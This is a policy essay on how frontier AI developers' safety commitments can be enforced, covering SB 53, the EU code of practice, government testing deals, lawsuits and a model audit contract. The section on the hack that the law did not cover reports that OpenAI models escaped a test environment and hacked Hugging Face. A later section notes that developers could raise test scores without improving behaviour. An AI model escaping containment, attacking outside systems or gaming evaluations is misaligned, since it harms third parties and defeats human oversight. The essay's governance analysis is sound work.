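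The deadline worked because anyone could check whether OpenAI had met it. Outsiders have no comparable way to tell whether the directors ignored profit when they approved a model.

### California's SB 53

The memorandum binds only OpenAI, but California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) also covers its competitors. Since 1 January 2026, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations has had to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company deals with catastrophic risks, defined as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

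SB 53 makes it a violation for a company to break its own framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, whereas the Seoul commitments set no specific penalty. SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) calls this combination of company-written rules and public checks "flexibility with independent accountability".

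The company still chooses most of the rules it must follow, and it can weaken them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A $1 million penalty is only 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. If an early release were worth $100 million, the company would not be deterred even if it were sure to be penalised, unless a court counted more than a hundred violations.

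The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, when a watchdog group said that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance". Under SB 53, a judge, and not just OpenAI, can decide what the wording of OpenAI's framework means. Only the attorney general can bring such a case, but according to the law firm Steptoe, employees can sue if a company retaliates against them for reporting a problem.

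### The hack that the law did not cover

California's SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury (The National Law Review). Losing control of a model counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face after escaping from a test environment. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state judged the hack to be below the reporting threshold, though OpenAI disclosed it anyway.

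OpenAI had once opposed SB 53. In August it asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The proposal covered only conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential data. It would also bind OpenAI's competitors, which makes the request less surprising.

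Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his earlier, stricter bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. Around the start of December 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta and a state senator proposed another bill, which would set "speed limits" on AI development (CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026)). New York and Illinois have also passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress could still replace all three states' laws with a weaker federal one.

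### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Developers must document their models and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act states these duties broadly, so the European Commission had independent experts draft a more detailed code of practice.

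Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses still has to obey the Act. A signatory can use the code to show compliance, while a non-signatory must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The Commission has said it will concentrate on whether signatories follow the code, and it may take their commitments into account when setting fines. Signing therefore reduces a company's legal uncertainty but also gives officials a detailed list of promises to check. A company that later withdrew would lose the benefits of signing but would still be bound by the Act.

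OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and no large Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

The safety chapter is stricter than SB 53 in some respects. A signatory must send the Commission's AI Office its safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk. It must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if no one was hurt. But the Act mainly applies to models that a company has put on the European market, so it might not cover every incident during internal testing.

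Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million, several hundred times the maximum for one violation in California. The Commission can also demand documents, test a model and order a company to withdraw it from the market. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on sale before August 2025 into compliance.

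Enforcement will probably start slowly. Under another EU law, the Commission took two years to fine X after opening formal proceedings. But the AI Act also gives the Commission an option short of a fine. If it finds a systemic risk and the developer offers to fix the problem, it can make that offer legally binding, so a developer could negotiate its own terms and the Commission could still enforce them.

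### Testing agreements

The US government signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, and signed agreements with three more developers in May 2026. Rozen, Acharya and Shakil, reporting for Reuters, describe the testing as voluntary and note that details of the May agreements later disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. Without published terms, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer must give notice before withdrawing, or how much. Britain has published memorandums with several developers, including OpenAI, but these are statements of intent that do not legally bind either side.

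However, the US government can pressure developers without a contract. The June 2026 executive order on voluntary cooperation asked developers to share models with the government 30 days before a wider release. The order disclaimed any intention to create a licensing regime, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. But the export-control directive of 12 June led Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models. About two weeks later, officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners.

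That was the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a competitor. It agreed to the request, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* later described government approval of the partner lists for both companies' restricted models. The White House still called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

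A developer may therefore face considerable practical pressure to comply with the testing agreements, though little of that pressure comes from the agreements themselves. The developer has less protection. No published term gives it a remedy if officials keep a model under review for longer than they promised.

### How Washington interrupted British testing

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested leading models before release since the government set it up in 2023. *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, 2026), published in City AM on 25 September, reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until American agencies had tested them. Politico had broken the story the day before, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan,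 2026). A senior American official said the request was made "because they're American companies".

Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute and said only a set of American organisations could use it. The company said it was working with the US government to widen access as quickly as possible. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that the institute had not received the model, but said it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

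Britain had no legal claim against Anthropic because the company had never been obliged to hand over its models. A binding contract might not have helped much, because commercial contracts commonly excuse a party when its own government forbids performance, and Washington could have turned its request into an export-control order. Anthropic had received such an order in June, so it had good reason not to treat a request as optional.

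On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had already reversed the restriction, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). British testers could again receive models early, but only because US policy had changed. Britain could protect its access better through an agreement with the US government than through another memorandum with a company. It could also make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, though a developer might then delay its British launch.

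### Deception, negligence and securities claims

A pledge that sets no penalty for breaking it can still be used as evidence in a lawsuit. The most direct route is consumer protection law, which forbids companies from misleading the public. If a developer says it monitors every model during testing but does not, officials can sue over the false statement without showing that the pledge was a contract.

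Bonta has chosen this route against OpenAI. His office subpoenaed the company in late September 2026 as part of its investigation of the Hugging Face hack (California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). He sued the company in mid-November. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) says OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) adds that the suit accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as public safety, and a court can order the defendant to stop causing it.

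Bonta still has to prove these allegations, but the case shows why general law matters. It allowed him to go to court over the hack within four months, even though SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it. Federal officials may also act. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, cites reports that the Federal Trade Commission was stepping up an investigation of OpenAI and other developers.

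Victims of an accident can use a developer's pledge as evidence in a negligence claim. Suppose a developer promises to cut off a model's internet access during dangerous tests, fails to do so, and the model shuts down a hospital's computers. The hospital would have to prove that the developer did not take reasonable care and that this caused the damage. The broken promise would show that the developer knew of the danger and had thought of a practical precaution. It would not by itself prove a lack of reasonable care, because a company can set itself a higher standard than the law requires. If most large developers had made the same promise, the hospital could also argue that the precaution was normal in the industry. Many American courts limit negligence claims for purely financial losses, so a business that lost only revenue might recover nothing.

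Investors can bring a separate claim against a company that misleads them about something important to its value. After an explosion killed 29 people at one of Massey Energy's coal mines in 2010, shareholders sued over the company's claims about its safety record, and the case settled for $265 million. In 2023 an American appeal court let shareholders sue Facebook for describing the misuse of its data as only a possible risk when it had already happened. An AI developer that sells shares to the public could face a similar claim if it described loss of control as hypothetical after its models had hacked someone. The compensation would go to investors, though, not to the people whose computers the models had damaged.

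Vague statements are safer for a company under all three kinds of law. A court is unlikely to treat "we take safety seriously" as a factual claim, while "we test every model for 30 days" is either true or false. A developer worried about lawsuits may therefore promise less, as xAI did when it listed procedures it "may utilize". SB 53 and the AI Act limit this by requiring large developers to put their safety measures in writing.

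## Which lessons carry over to AI developers, and what would an enforceable agreement contain?

The precedents carry over best on practical questions, such as who checks a company's conduct and what the company loses by breaking an agreement. They are a poorer guide to how much power AI developers have, because the developers hold no territory, compete with one another, and depend heavily on their home government. A government could turn the White House accord's promise to hire an outside auditor into a contract term that a court would enforce, but the contract could not supply a method for proving that a model is safe.

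### The comparison with the East India Company

*The Invisible Charter*, a paper for a machine-learning workshop, argues that frontier AI developers are repeating the East India Company's path from trading to governing. The developers supply models to countries that cannot audit them, build their own or realistically refuse them. As a country comes to rely on the models, the supplier gains the power to set norms there. The paper proposes fairer access to computing power, compulsory transparency about how models behave, and guarantees that a country can switch suppliers.

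AI developers differ most from the East India Company in their power to coerce. The Company had an army and taxed the people of Bengal, who could not switch to a competitor. An AI developer has to attract customers, and a government that dislikes its terms can go to another developer. But competition also weakens governments' bargaining power. Parliament could charge the Company for renewing its monopoly, whereas no AI developer holds a charter that will expire. Each developer can also argue, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause, that restraint would only help its rivals.

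| | East India Company | Oil concession holder | Frontier AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of its rights | A charter with an expiry date | A contract with the host state | Ordinary company law |
| Force and territory | An army and a tax base | Oilfields, but no army | Neither |
| Competition | A legal monopoly until 1813 in India | Exclusive rights in one area | Several rivals with similar products |
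| What a government can withhold | Renewal and loans | The oil | Chips, power, export permission and public contracts |
| What outsiders can measure | Very little | Tons of oil | Computing power, more easily than safety |

AI developers also depend on their home state more than the Company did. The Company raised its own troops and revenue in India, while American developers need electricity, courts that protect their property, and advanced chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in the AI supply chain involve only one to three companies. By comparison, six to 59 manufacturers make each of the goods that governments control because of their nuclear uses. A government with authority over the few companies in the AI supply chain could prevent a developer from training its next model.

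The comparison works better for countries with neither a large developer nor a chip industry, because they have little influence over the company or its home government. Even Britain temporarily lost early access to new models in September 2026, at the US government's request.

Parliament relied on accounts that the Company drew up, and AI developers' home governments likewise learn much of what they know about unreleased models from the developers.

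### Fixed data centres and movable models

A data centre seems an ideal example of the obsolescing bargain, in which a company loses bargaining power once it has built something it cannot move. Belfield estimated in 2024 that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need about 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people, and hundreds of billions of dollars in total investment. Once a developer has built on that scale, the host government can raise its taxes or its electricity prices.

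The host would find it harder to seize the most valuable part of the business. A developer can copy a model's weights to another country, and its researchers can move too. A state that seized the data center would have the chips, but perhaps not the latest model or anyone able to train its successor. It might end up like Iran in 1951, which had the oilfields and the refinery but could not sell the oil. Chips also become outdated within a few years, so the developer must regularly decide whether to invest again, and a host that wants new chips has reason to treat the developer well.

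This mobility protects a developer mainly from foreign host governments, because its home government can use export controls to stop it from taking models or chips abroad.

A government that buys AI could face the obsolescing bargain in reverse. Suppose a tax authority could replace its AI supplier for $20 million in the first year. By the fifth year, it has rebuilt its systems around the supplier's model, and switching would cost $1 billion. If the supplier then breaches the contract and costs the authority $100 million, the authority can no longer credibly threaten to cancel. It could slow this loss of leverage by keeping a second supplier in use and storing its data in formats that other models can read. It should also settle inspection terms before it comes to depend on the model.

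### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary bargain. A statute would let the government authorise private bodies to certify frontier developers. A developer that opted in would have to show one of these bodies that it met a heightened standard of care, which might cover research on controlling models, monitoring for illicit use, and giving the government models to test before release. In return, it would be protected from tort claims (civil claims such as negligence) over users' misuse of its models. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to empty a pension fund, the fund could sue the criminal but probably not the developer.

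Ball proposes certifying the company rather than each model, because developers update their models almost every week. The protection would not cover claims under civil rights or consumer protection law, so a state could still sue a certified developer for misleading the public about safety.

Several certifiers would compete on cost and methods. That could produce better audits, but also lenient ones if developers choose their own certifiers. Ball relies on government oversight and other safeguards to prevent a race to the bottom. Facebook's first assessor missed the company's violations, so the overseer would probably have to check some of the certifiers' work itself.

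The number of developers that would join is also uncertain. A company that expects to win most misuse lawsuits gains little from the protection, while one that fears losing them has to trust that a later legislature will not repeal the protection.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects this kind of trade. "Simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability," he wrote, as quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees, though both men think liability alone cannot make AI safe. Legislators could meet part of the objection by withdrawing the protection from any developer that misled its certifier or knew about a particular misuse and did nothing. Victims of other misuse would still lose a claim, because the protection is offered to get developers to volunteer.

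### Legislation that covers every developer

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a law instead of a separate agreement with each company. His five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way to pace development as a whole.

*AI*, a newsletter commentary (Parekh, 2026), explains how most of this would work. Developers would assess every frontier model when they began to train it or use it internally. Government agencies, or outside testers they licensed, would look for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. The evaluators would have the same access as employees, much as bank examiners do. The government could block a release or even a training run, but only through a defined process. Amodei would base the limits on a model's capabilities rather than the computing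 power used to train it, because that rewards companies for making capable models safer. Parekh calls the result "something close to a license to train".

The speed limit would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers that hopelessly short. If rapid self-improvement ran through six generations of models, as he supposes it might, the waits would add only 84 days in total.

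Under Amodei's plan, developers would gain a set of rules that also bound their competitors, which would remove Anthropic's stated reason for dropping its promise to pause. They would also gain some protection from sudden government orders like the export-control directive of June 2026, but they would receive no money or immunity.

David Sacks, the White House adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes regulation to suit itself. Amodei had already acknowledged in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that Anthropic's support for regulation attracted this accusation. In his reply to that essay, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees that commercial races are dangerous, but he points out that Anthropic is winning this one and doubts that the industry should police itself. His criticism is a reason to give the decisions to public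 officials, which Amodei's later plan partly does, while Sacks objects to the plan itself.

The charge of regulatory capture has some merit. Embedded evaluators would cost a small company proportionately more than Anthropic, and a licence to train could keep newcomers out. But a waiting period for the most advanced models would first delay whichever company was ahead, and capability thresholds would exempt small developers until their models became dangerous. Legislators could reduce the risk of capture by having independent experts set those thresholds.

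The industry's apparent agreement is harder to interpret. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day. Market leaders might do that because they are frightened, or because they expect to cope with the limits better than their rivals. Their proposals also differ. OpenAI's leaders want shared limits on AI capabilities that would rise only as safeguards were shown to work, but Parekh notes that their essay gives the government no role and includes no means of enforcement.

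The companies could not safely impose such limits by themselves, because competitors that agree to delay their products risk breaking antitrust law, however good their reasons. Ball warns that even sharing safety research directly could create antitrust problems, and he would pass the information through the government or a private certifier. A statute largely avoids the problem because each company is then obeying the law rather than an agreement with its rivals. The accord gives its signatories less protection. They have agreed to meet to develop common standards, and a discussion of testing methods is much easier to defend in court than one about release dates.

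### A joint project and an international compact

Belfield would go further and bring frontier development into a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. After a pilot project, the partners would gradually increase their investment and absorb the remaining private projects. Governments would offer access to advanced chips, secure sites and presumably much of the money. Companies would give up conducting their largest training runs alone. Belfield argues that this would be safer, more secure and more legitimate than leaving the work to large technology companies or a single country.

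Belfield also uses access to chips as the inducement in the regulations he proposes alongside the project. A company that refused oversight could not assemble enough chips for a frontier training run, and a country without certified regulation could not import them. All of this assumes progress will continue to require enormous amounts of computing power. Belfield accepts that his case would be much weaker if developers found more efficient methods or could spread training across many sites.

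Earlier partnerships also suggest that a government that owned part of the leading AI project might be reluctant to delay a model it wanted to use. Britain, as majority owner of the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, got cheap naval fuel partly at Persia's expense, and the Dutch East India Company's directors often came from the governing families. The smaller allies would need a treaty to guarantee them access, since an informal American request was enough to interrupt Britain's access.

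Britain's proposal is much looser. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a November 2026 announcement, the UK Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". Governments would agree on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Developers would have no direct obligations or benefits unless governments wrote the principles into their own laws. The Compact may therefore be as weak as the Christchurch Call, which had no numerical targets or penalties. The Compact's advantage is that the G20 includes China, whose developers are outside any contract between the US government and American companies.

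### The auditor promise as a contract term

The accord calls for an external auditor but, as Stan notes, sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. The draft below fills that gap and several others. It is an illustration based on the precedents, and no government or developer has proposed it.

The draft assumes that a federal agency is buying the developer's models and makes the audit a condition of the purchase. American courts generally enforce a promise as a contract only if the other side gives something in return, and the accord's four commitments all come from the companies. The agency would also need clear statutory authority to agree to the term, as the regulators had in the savings bank cases.

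| Element | Draft term | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | The agency approves the auditor and alone may dismiss it. The auditor may do no other work for the developer during the contract or for two years afterwards. | The FTC can remove the assessor under Facebook's 2019 order. |
| Access | The auditor may test any model in training, internal use or public release, read the monitoring records and interview staff in private. | The same order makes the assessor do its own sampling and testing. |
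| Completion | The auditor delivers its first report by 30 June 2027 and another every six months. | OpenAI met a one-year deadline to add a director to its nonprofit's board. |
| Report | The developer's board committee and the FTC receive the full report on the same day. The auditor publishes a summary within 30 days. | Engineers published their findings under the Bangladesh Accord. |
| Right to sue | The agency may sue, and so may the attorney general of the developer's home state. | Unions could bring claims under the Bangladesh Accord without a government's help. |
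| Remedy | A court may order the developer to cooperate. While a report is late through the developer's fault, it may not release a more capable model. | OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release. |
| Amendment | Both parties must consent in writing and publish the change. If they cannot agree on new tests, an expert named in the contract decides. | Aminoil's 1961 agreement required talks but named nobody to set the terms if they failed. |
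| Exit | The term lasts five years. If the agency stops buying the models sooner, the audits continue for two more years. | Sunset clauses preserve treaty protection after a state withdraws. |

The hold on new releases is the most important of these terms. Suppose a developer could release a model 60 days early by obstructing an audit, and would earn $5 million a day, or $300 million in total. If it had an even chance of escaping a penalty, a fine would have to exceed $600 million to deter it. A contract cannot easily impose such a fine, because American courts usually refuse to enforce a sum that punishes a breach instead of estimating the loss, and nobody could convincingly estimate the loss from a missing audit. The hold is meant to remove the $300 million gain by preventing the early release. The government might still need a court order against a developer that ignored the hold, but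 a public release would make the breach obvious. A government that wants large fines should put them in a statute, as the European Union has done.

The draft sends the report to the FTC rather than the White House task force because the FTC exists under a statute and can sue companies that mislead the public, whereas a president can dissolve a task force at any time. The task force's members would probably still hear of any serious finding, since the FTC's chairman helps lead it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

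A second claimant is useful because the agency might depend on the model too much to sue. The contract would have to expressly name the state attorney general as a claimant, since courts seldom let outsiders enforce a government contract. A state official may have political reasons for suing, so the draft lets the state sue only over the audit, not over the purchase.

A developer could reasonably ask for two protections in return for accepting the hold. The contract could lift the hold if the auditor was late through no fault of the developer, and it could make the auditor liable for leaking trade secrets. These terms would give the developer more certainty than it has now, when officials can ask it to delay a model without promising to answer by a set date.

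The five-year limit may help either side. Parliament gained from the expiry of the East India Company's charters because the Company badly needed them renewed. An agency would have that advantage in 2032 only if the developer still wanted the agency's business more than the agency wanted the model.

The term would not bind developers that sold nothing to the government. Congress could place a comparable burden on those developers, as the states did with small cigarette makers that stayed out of the tobacco settlement.

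### Problems that drafting cannot solve

An auditor can confirm that a developer ran a test, but may not know whether a model that passed is safe. The tobacco auditor counts cigarettes, which are easy to define. Ball writes that researchers do not fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them, and he doubts they will ever solve these problems perfectly. European cars improved more in laboratory tests than on the road, and an AI developer could likewise improve its test scores more than its models' behaviour. For now, a contract can enforce access, dates and honest reporting much more reliably than safety.

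A detailed public report on a model's ability to design a weapon or break into a bank could help criminals, so outsiders would see only a summary and would have to trust the FTC with the rest. The auditor's access also gives thieves another target to bribe or hack. Belfield reported in 2024 that no developer met even the third of the research institute RAND's five security levels, the level that should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders.

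Technical checks may reduce the need for access in some cases. Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that did not answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor could detect this without seeing what the chip was computing, but could not determine whether the resulting model was dangerous.

No American contract can bind rivals abroad. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would require many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. However, he supports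 coordinating with China on safety and has welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

A developer's lawyers would probably raise the same disagreement when they read the draft. They might ask for an exception that lifted the hold whenever a foreign company released a comparable model. If several foreign rivals were only a few months behind, the exception could apply for much of the contract's term.
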